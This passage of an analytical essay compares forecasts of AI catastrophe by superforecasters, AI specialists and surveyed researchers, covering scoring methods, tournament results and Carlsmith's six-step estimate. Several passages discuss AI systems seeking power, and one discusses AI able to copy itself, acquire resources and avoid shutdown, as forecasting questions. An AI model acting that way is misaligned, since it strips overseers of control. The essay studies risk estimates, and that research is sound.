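|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training and with it | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | Yes | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | No | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The first two rows isolate the effects of training and teamwork fairly well, because people were randomly assigned to them. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. It worked almost entirely by reducing noise. A common procedure could well reduce noise, and it would also make people's methods more alike, though the researchers did not test that.

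The third row combines the effects of selection and teamwork, because superforecasters were chosen for their high scores and then worked with other superforecasters. To isolate the effect of selection, the project would have had to assign some top scorers at random to work alone. Satopää and colleagues suggest that elite teams help forecasters converge on more reliable judgments, but they offer this interpretation after the fact and warn against hindsight.

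Some convergence follows from accuracy itself, because people who are all close to the truth must be fairly close to one another. Satopää and colleagues' estimates give an idea of how much. Let γ stand for a forecaster's information, where 1 would be perfect, and δ for noise. If forecasters' errors are unrelated, the correlation between two people's readings of the evidence is

γ² / (γ + δ).

This comes to 0.08 for untrained individuals (γ = 0.32, δ = 1.02) and 0.41 for superforecasters (γ = 0.60, δ = 0.28). The superforecasters would agree much more, even though they are assumed to share no errors. This kind of agreement comes from competence, like the agreement among the agents who did best on smooth circles, and is no reason to add less accurate people to the group.

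These calculations concern forecasters' answers, while Hong and Page's argument is about the methods people use to find answers. Satopää and colleagues say of their model that "All that matters is the final judgment, not how the forecaster reached it." Two forecasters with the same low noise might have used quite different methods.

One of their findings does hint that selection by score might encourage extreme forecasts. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they pushed their forecasts for unlikely events too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying too hard to win. Rounding a small probability down to almost nothing usually improves a forecaster's score slightly, but it hurts the score badly when the event happens. People who compete for first place may all learn to take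 that gamble, which could lead them to underestimate the risk of human extinction.

### Shared information and "extremizing"

Another measure of likeness is how much information forecasters share. This determines whether it helps to *extremize* their average forecast, which means pushing it away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a clue that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%. If the clues are independent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew both would have odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, and the average is too low. If both people found the same clue, 70% is already right and extremizing makes it worse.

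The Good Judgment Project extremized its combined forecasts, meaning it moved them closer to 0% or 100%, and Mellers and colleagues report that its best algorithm included this step. That fits with participants having held different pieces of information, although extremizing can also help when individual forecasts are too cautious. The gain from extremizing would be a useful test of whether superforecasters had already pooled what they knew. If they had, extremizing should improve their average forecast less than it improves the average of strangers.

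*Partial Information Framework* (2015) estimated the overlap more directly, from the forecasts of 100 participants in the project, 31 of them superforecasters. The superforecasters generally had more information than people working alone. The more information a forecaster had, the more it overlapped with everyone else's, as it must when someone has most of the available information. Yet the estimates showed that information was highly diverse across the whole group. This counts against a strong version of the claim that accurate forecasters are alike, but the sample mixed superforecasters with ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show how much the superforecasters differed from one another.

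Two people may also have different information but use the same method. For example, they may follow different news but both start from the historical frequency. Pooling their information would improve their forecast, but any flaw in the method would affect them both.

Forecasters in the tournament had a good reason to adopt that rule. The status quo changed in only about 19% of the questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed. Most groups of forecasters expected too much change, but superforecasters did not. Selecting people by score may therefore favour those who are slow to expect upheaval. That is good judgment on questions about elections and treaties, but it may be less useful for AI, where the dangerous event would have no precedent and so no historical frequency to start from.

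### Why nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe

A Brier score requires an outcome, and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 won't have one for decades. If extinction occurs, no one will be able to score the forecasts of it.

Waiting would not solve the problem anyway, because one outcome is very weak evidence of who judged a rare risk well. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.000002 and 0.0018. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the first expert's is better even if the true risk was 3%. The usual remedy is to score people on many questions, but rare events need a great many. Among 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, and for AI catastrophe we can observe only one outcome.

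Karger says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. Someone who is good at distinguishing a 60% chance from a 70% chance may not be good at distinguishing a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

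One reply is that accuracy on short-run questions can stand in for the missing measure. Murphy and colleagues hope to use it this way, by seeing which of their panelists do well on early questions and what those people expect in the long run. The tournament data lend the idea some support. Superforecasters were already ahead in the first week a question was open, with an average Brier score of 0.25 against 0.40 for trained teams. So their advantage doesn't come only from following the news and revising their forecasts, a skill that is of little use for a forecast about 2100. But even they did far better when the outcome was near. By the last week, their score was 0.07, against 0.16 for trained teams.

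The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the 38 short-run questions that had answers by mid-2025. Accuracy on these questions was also not correlated with people's views on long-run risk. Superforecasters stand out for their forecasting scores in geopolitics, but they did not stand out here, so it is hard to argue that those scores identify the best judges of AI catastrophe.

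In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a different substitute, *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. A team can then find out within days how well it predicted the other's view of a risk decades away. If the teams cannot collude and everyone expects the others to think hard, the best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer, because the other team will be trying to do the same. Karger and colleagues report that these scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least in the short run, but they regard the method as an imperfect proxy whose credibility has to be established.

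Researchers can check the correlation only on questions with known answers, where they can score forecasts directly and don't need a substitute. On questions without known answers, reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what their peers think. Suppose every member of the other team puts a risk at 1% when the truth is 10%. A forecaster who sees the team's mistake must still answer 1% to score well. Organisers who chose AI risk experts by this measure would favour those who best predict the consensus, and would come closer to creating Hong and Page's uniform top group than any existing selection method does.

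A similar conflict arose in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people strongly convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, they would lose points for this error whether or not they were right about AI.

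## How far apart the experts' estimates of catastrophe are

When the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at 2.13%. Both groups had answered the same questions and spent months debating them. That makes the tournament a better guide to the experts' disagreement than a list of p(doom) figures, since each person may mean something different by "doom".

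### How the tournament worked

The tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger recalls that earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. Participants got about three pages on what would count as a catastrophe caused by AI.

About 500 people applied. Research assistants judged which applicants were experts and in what fields, and the organisers took more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions were about AI. The AI specialists could include AI researchers and AI safety researchers. Karger warns that the selected experts do not represent experts in general, since they wanted to spend four months making forecasts.

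The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, swaps these two numbers. That must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The participants forecast first alone and then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth and last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

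At every stage participants also explained their numbers in writing, and they produced more than five million words.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded persuasion, paying cash to the participants whose comments teammates voted most useful. For the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring. But the tournament's widely quoted figures are mostly the participants' own beliefs, which Karger describes as unincentivised. Participants had no financial reason to distort those answers or to take much care over them.

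### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for 88 superforecasters and 30 AI specialists, one of whom did not answer on extinction.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction: AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
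| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

The disagreement grows in percentage points as people look further ahead, from about a third of a point for a catastrophe by 2030 to almost ten points for one by 2100, although it shrinks as a ratio. Percentage points matter more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected number of deaths rises in proportion to the probability.

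The specialists were gloomier than the superforecasters about some risks but not all. The two groups gave almost identical estimates of the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100. Karger notes that history provides the best data on this risk. There is less data on nuclear war, and the nuclear specialists' median estimate for extinction was about seven times the superforecasters'. For all causes together, the specialists gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

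The groups also agreed more closely on what to do than on how likely disaster was. The organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they were asked to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, and only in the survey after the tournament. They had rated nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so they seem to have thought that AI was more neglected.

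In the same survey, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI specialists estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians on the same assumption were 3% and 7%. The specialists' median for 2100 was thus about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, while for 2200 it was just over twice as high. So at least some of the disagreement is about when such AI will arrive and how soon it would do harm.

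### Four months of argument

Karger and colleagues conclude that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views, though the gap between their median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. Before anyone had seen anyone else's forecast, the specialists' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

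The apparent convergence came only from the specialists. The superforecasters became slightly less worried after hearing the specialists' case for worrying. Karger also puts little weight on the change, which is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts were independent of one another. That is hard to believe of people who had spent months in discussion. He adds that news about growing interest in AI safety may have reassured the specialists.

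Many participants also left. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the drop-out rate at 51% for specialists and 19% for superforecasters. When half a group leaves, its median can move without anyone changing their mind. If five people say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%, but if the two most worried leave, it falls to 2%. Karger accepts that the departures are a serious problem for measuring changes of opinion. He thinks the final figures are still sound, because those who stayed changed little and those who left would probably have changed little too. His argument doesn't address the possibility that those who left held different views from the start.

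Karger read the debates as they happened and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He describes a specialist who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that Ord was just one philosopher with an opinion. Such exchanges kept returning to the same arguments. In other debates, people revised their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

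Better conversations might not have helped much. For its later project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either very concerned or very sceptical about AI. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well. The two sides began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and neither substantially changed its view.

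Hong and Page's agents all recognise a higher point on the circle when one of them finds it, but a superforecaster who hears a specialist say 12% has no way to check whether that is more accurate than 2%. A group can share a better solution only if its members can recognise one, so even very different forecasters may gain little from talking to each other about the year 2100.

### Disagreement inside each group

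Individual estimates differed far more than the two medians, which were a factor of eight apart. The organisers released everyone's answers, and among the superforecasters the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two were far lower.

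A ratio of 100 billion exaggerates the disagreement, though. Someone who says one in a billion and someone who says one in a trillion both mean that it won't happen, and neither has evidence for choosing one number over the other. The spread among the AI specialists is more meaningful, because someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain should live and vote differently from someone who gives it one chance in a thousand.

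The tournament also had 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole, who agreed with each other much more than the other groups did. Their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 varied by only a factor of ten to a hundred, with almost no outliers. Of the tournament's results, this one best supports the criticism that people in the existential risk field think too much alike. But 15 people is a very small sample, and the same group's estimates of extinction from AI by 2030 varied widely.

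There is no comparable set of forecasts for AI safety researchers. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term risks from AI estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Their median estimate was 30%, and the estimates again varied widely. This outcome is much broader than extinction, so the 30% can't be compared with the tournament's 3%. But the spread suggests that even people who chose their careers because of the danger disagree about how likely it is.

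One way of choosing participants did produce agreement. Hadshar separates out the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted what other people would say:

| AI catastrophe | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI specialists | 5% | 12% |
| All superforecasters | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists with the best reciprocal scores | 0.5% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.46% | 1.82% |

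On a panel made up of these people, specialists and superforecasters would appear to nearly agree. But the panel would contain only five AI specialists, so the figures could easily be due to chance. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters got their better scores from predicting other superforecasters, and suggests that this may reflect how much time they had spent comparing forecasts with one another. Still, the apparent agreement is what one would expect if reciprocal scoring rewards people for being near the consensus.

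The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who rated the risk from AI higher tended to rate the risks from biology and nuclear weapons higher too. So the participants differed partly in how dangerous they thought the world was in general. Karger thinks this could reflect either general optimism or pessimism, or a reasoned belief that the dangers increase one another, for example because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In either case, thirty different estimates of AI risk reflect fewer than thirty separate judgments about AI.

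### One in fifty, or one in thirty million

Some of the spread may come from how people express small probabilities. When the organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the specialists'. They then asked again with a list of unlikely events and their known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning (about one in 300,000). The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

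The list may have corrected a mistake, since few people have a good sense of the difference between 2% and one in a million, or it may have pulled their answers down. When the organisers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. Karger says this could mean that they were badly calibrated, or that they wanted to say "very unlikely" and picked the nearest number available.

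As of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried this on specialists or superforecasters. In the comments on the announcement, an employee of the Institute expected a weaker effect on them, because most specialists already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the difference between 12% and 2%. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Some of the worried superforecasters would have given a lower number.

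### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the largest set of answers from that group, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Unlike the tournament's participants, the researchers did not debate their answers or earn anything for accuracy. To study the effect of wording, Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question about extinction and gave different versions to different people. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction alone.

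| What would cause the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the first. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet the researchers who read about losing control gave a median twice as high. The medians for these two versions were the same in 2022, when far fewer people answered them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling. The wording seems to have brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome feel more likely.

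The answers were lopsided, with the mean well above the median. For the first version of the question, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of the researchers must have answered at least 19%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty danger or that AI researchers on average see a danger of about one in six.

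Researchers still use these figures as a benchmark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with the opinions of an audience at Harvard, who answered almost the same question as the one in the first row. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. The paper lists several reasons for the difference, including slightly different wording, more than two years of progress in AI, and the audience's self-selection. People who choose to attend an event about the end of the world are unlikely to be a random sample, and the same caution applies, less strongly, to people who volunteer to forecast it.

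### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

By 2026 the superforecasters' expectations of AI had moved much closer to the experts', though their estimates of catastrophe may not have. The evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the panel's 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues measured how much the experts disagreed. Their forecasts covered such things as AI's share of American electricity use in 2030, for which the median was 7%. An expert who answers a question like that also has doubts about the answer, so the total variation in the forecasts has two parts:

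total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' central estimates.

Suppose one expert expects 5%, another expects 9%, and each has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance within each forecast is 4. The central estimates lie 2 points either side of their average, so the variance between the experts is also 4, and each part makes up half of the total. If the experts had given identical forecasts, the variance between them would have been zero. Murphy and colleagues found a roughly even split across the panel, which means the typical expert's own uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement between experts.

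The eighth wave of the survey ran in April and May 2026. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, a "technology of the decade". The table shows the average probability each group gave to the three highest levels.

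| Level of importance by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8: technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025, which allows a rare comparison of the same people over time. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

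The superforecasters used to expect a longer wait for advanced AI than the experts did, but they no longer do. In the tournament, they expected it in 2060 and the specialists expected it in 2046. In the 2026 survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The tournament and the survey used different definitions, so we can compare which group expected the longer wait but not the years.

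A technology can be as important as agriculture without being dangerous, and it might do enormous good. Most of the superforecasters (69.8%) and most of the experts (57.5%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, did ask about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses nearly the same definition as the tournament but asks for separate forecasts for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's forecasts:

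| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A typical expert's estimate of the risk for 2100 is five times as high under the rapid-progress scenario. The AI specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed by about the same ratio in 2022.

Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median is below the 12% that the tournament's 30 AI specialists gave. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because most of the panel's experts are economists, policy specialists or people from industry. Calculating a single overall figure for 2026 would also require the odds of each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers had to correct their first account of those odds, because the question had asked people to predict the panel's later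 verdict on AI progress, not the progress itself.

The Institute's summary gives medians for catastrophe only for the experts, so it is harder to say whether the superforecasters' estimates have risen to match the experts'. On smaller disasters, the superforecasters are now more pessimistic. They see a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of coming by 2035. They also agreed on a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

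People can expect more accidents without expecting a catastrophe, and more accidents could even make one less likely. Some panelists argued that smaller disasters would act as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. So the old gap has clearly narrowed on how much AI will matter and when. But it was widest on the danger of mass death, and a superforecaster could accept all the newer forecasts and still hold the 2022 view of that danger.

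### A study that asked about 24 risks

In late 2025 a different group of 272 experts gave much higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had them rate 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to weapons and AI that pursues the wrong goals. The experts thought that if governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The worst was AI with dangerous capabilities, with an average estimate of 21.5%. The AI specialists in the tournament had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

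Most of this sixtyfold difference comes from how the two sources define "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues' study sets the threshold at one million deaths, compared with about 800 million in the tournament. It also counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democratic norms, even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the tournament's figures are medians. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the mean was three times the median, so this choice alone could make a large difference.

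The estimates may also depend on who rated which risk, because the experts estimated severity only for the risks they specialised in. People often study a danger because it worries them, which could push all 24 estimates upwards. The order changed somewhat when all the experts chose their main concerns from the whole list. Unsafe reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth in the specialists' severity estimates.

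Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% estimate, which can make the experts seem to agree more than they do. The interval describes the precision of the panel's average, and it gets narrower as more people answer, however much they disagree. If 50 experts had rated this risk, an interval of that width would imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and many of them would have answered below 5% or above 38%.

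Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which is designed to bring people closer to agreement. In each of three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, saw what their peers had written, and could change their minds. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a well-known expert, and the rounds clear up disagreements caused only by different understandings of a term. But people who see that they are far from the majority may also move towards it without having heard a good argument. The spread that remains after three rounds is therefore a low estimate of how much the experts differed at first. The tournament shows that people don't always converge in this way, since its participants also saw each other's forecasts and reasons, and could even earn money by persuading one another, but still disagreed.

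Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as 90% of the experts being within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts often reached consensus that a group was extremely vulnerable to a risk, for example that AI users are extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the standard, compared with only 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the scale itself. When the median is the highest score, at least half of the experts must have chosen it, which leaves less room to disagree.

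The experts agreed least about which risks concerned them most. Each named three of the 24 risks as their main concerns for the next five years. If they had picked at random, each risk would have been on about 12.5% of the lists. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5%.

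## Whether disagreement shows different ways of thinking

Experts who give very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe may still think in the same way. For example, two forecasters might both multiply the probabilities of the same six steps. If one gives each step 90% and the other gives each 50%, their final estimates are 53% and 1.6%. These differ 34-fold because the 1.8-fold difference at each step compounds over six steps (1.8⁶ ≈ 34).

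Experts who agree may also think quite differently. Suppose two other forecasters both say 5%. One looked at twenty earlier technologies that alarmed people and found that one did as much harm as people had feared. The other multiplied the probabilities of six steps that would lead to disaster. If researchers then discovered a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, the second forecaster would cut one of her probabilities, perhaps from 40% to 10%, which would lower her estimate from 5% to about 1%. The first would have no reason to change his estimate, because his list of technologies would be the same.

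The spread of estimates in a survey is therefore a poor measure of how much people's methods differ, which is what Hong and Page's theorem is about. Asking people how they reached their estimates and what would change their minds is more useful.

### One method with different numbers

The six-step forecasters are based on a real forecast. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier claims were true.

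| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
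| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A forecaster who couldn't tell the steps apart and gave each one 61% would get the same result.

Carlsmith warns that this method has several weaknesses. By the fifth step, forecasters must imagine a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, and they may not adjust their view of that world enough. They are also reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. At 60% a step, three steps give 22%, six give 5% and ten give 0.6%. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the claims were false, so the product is a lower bound. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but this is weak support because he had tried to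 keep the two sets of numbers consistent.

The method leaves much room for disagreement. Carlsmith's own answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for the six claims, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 it was above 10%. One person using one method thus produced answers that differed by a factor of about 40, while the tournament's two medians for AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of less than six.

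One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalled that about an eighth of the group had copied the steps of Carlsmith's estimate and put in their own numbers. This is one person's rough memory of one group, but it shows that at least some of the tournament's disagreement came from people using the same method. Carlsmith deliberately left out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so anyone who borrowed his six claims also copied that omission.

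### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The most detailed evidence about experts' methods comes from an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The project left out the many people whose views fall between these extremes, so it can show what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common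 they are. The organisers also looked for people who could present the concerned view clearly, which may have favoured those who argue for it in the usual way.

The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

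| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and not because of anything the sceptics had said.

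Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides had not understood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each side described the other's case well. For example, the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and that killing everyone is hard, and the concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them.

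A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The first argument on the concerned group's list was that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left it out when they described the concerned view. They may have overlooked it because few people made it. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making it in the final survey. But a participant had raised the same idea during the debates, calling the sceptics' way of reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

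Forecasters can reach very different estimates depending on whether they list what must go wrong for humanity to die out or what must go right for it to survive. If six things must go wrong, and each has a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is 1.6%. If six things must go right, and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 98.4%. In Hong and Page's terms, the two forecasters share a heuristic, multiplying the probabilities, but have different perspectives, or ways of representing the problem. This is a real difference in method, and forecasters who represent the problem differently might well notice different dangers and safeguards.

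### What would change their minds

Another possible explanation is that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would have an answer by 2030. For the 33 most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened.

The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the testers found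 these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would hardly change in either case. The gap between them would be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no". Combining the pair's estimates gives "yes" a 22% chance, so the expected gap is only about one point smaller than the original 22.7.

Learning the answer to even the best question would therefore remove only about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that would come from worried people becoming less worried if nothing alarming turned up, and little from sceptics becoming worried. Different expectations about the years to 2030 explain very little of the disagreement, at least as far as these questions could measure them.

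The answers are more useful as evidence about the groups' methods. The table shows each group's median forecast of existential catastrophe, assuming a particular event happens by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| No event assumed | 25% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue the right goals | 2% | 0.10% |
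| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |

The median sceptic and the median concerned participant both gave the theoretical solution a 5% chance, but it would make the concerned group far less worried and leave the sceptics' level of worry unchanged. One would expect this pattern from people with different methods, like the two forecasters who both said 5%. It may be partly because the concerned side would choose the experts who decided whether the solution was good enough. Sceptics who already put the risk at one in a thousand may also see little point in lowering their estimate, though they could have answered one in ten thousand.

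Each group expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much participants expected the answer to a question to change their forecasts, as a percentage of the most that any answer could change them. For the concerned group, a change of mind among researchers scored 2.43% and one among superforecasters scored 0.43%. For the sceptics, the figures were 0% and 1.15%. The participants would probably take such a change as a sign that people whose judgment they trust had seen good evidence, rather than simply follow the crowd. But when each side trusts only its own people's reading of the evidence, bringing together people with different methods is of limited use.

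### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation is that the two sides differed about the long run. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of severe outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. These are the median estimates of the chance that at least one of them happens:

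| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

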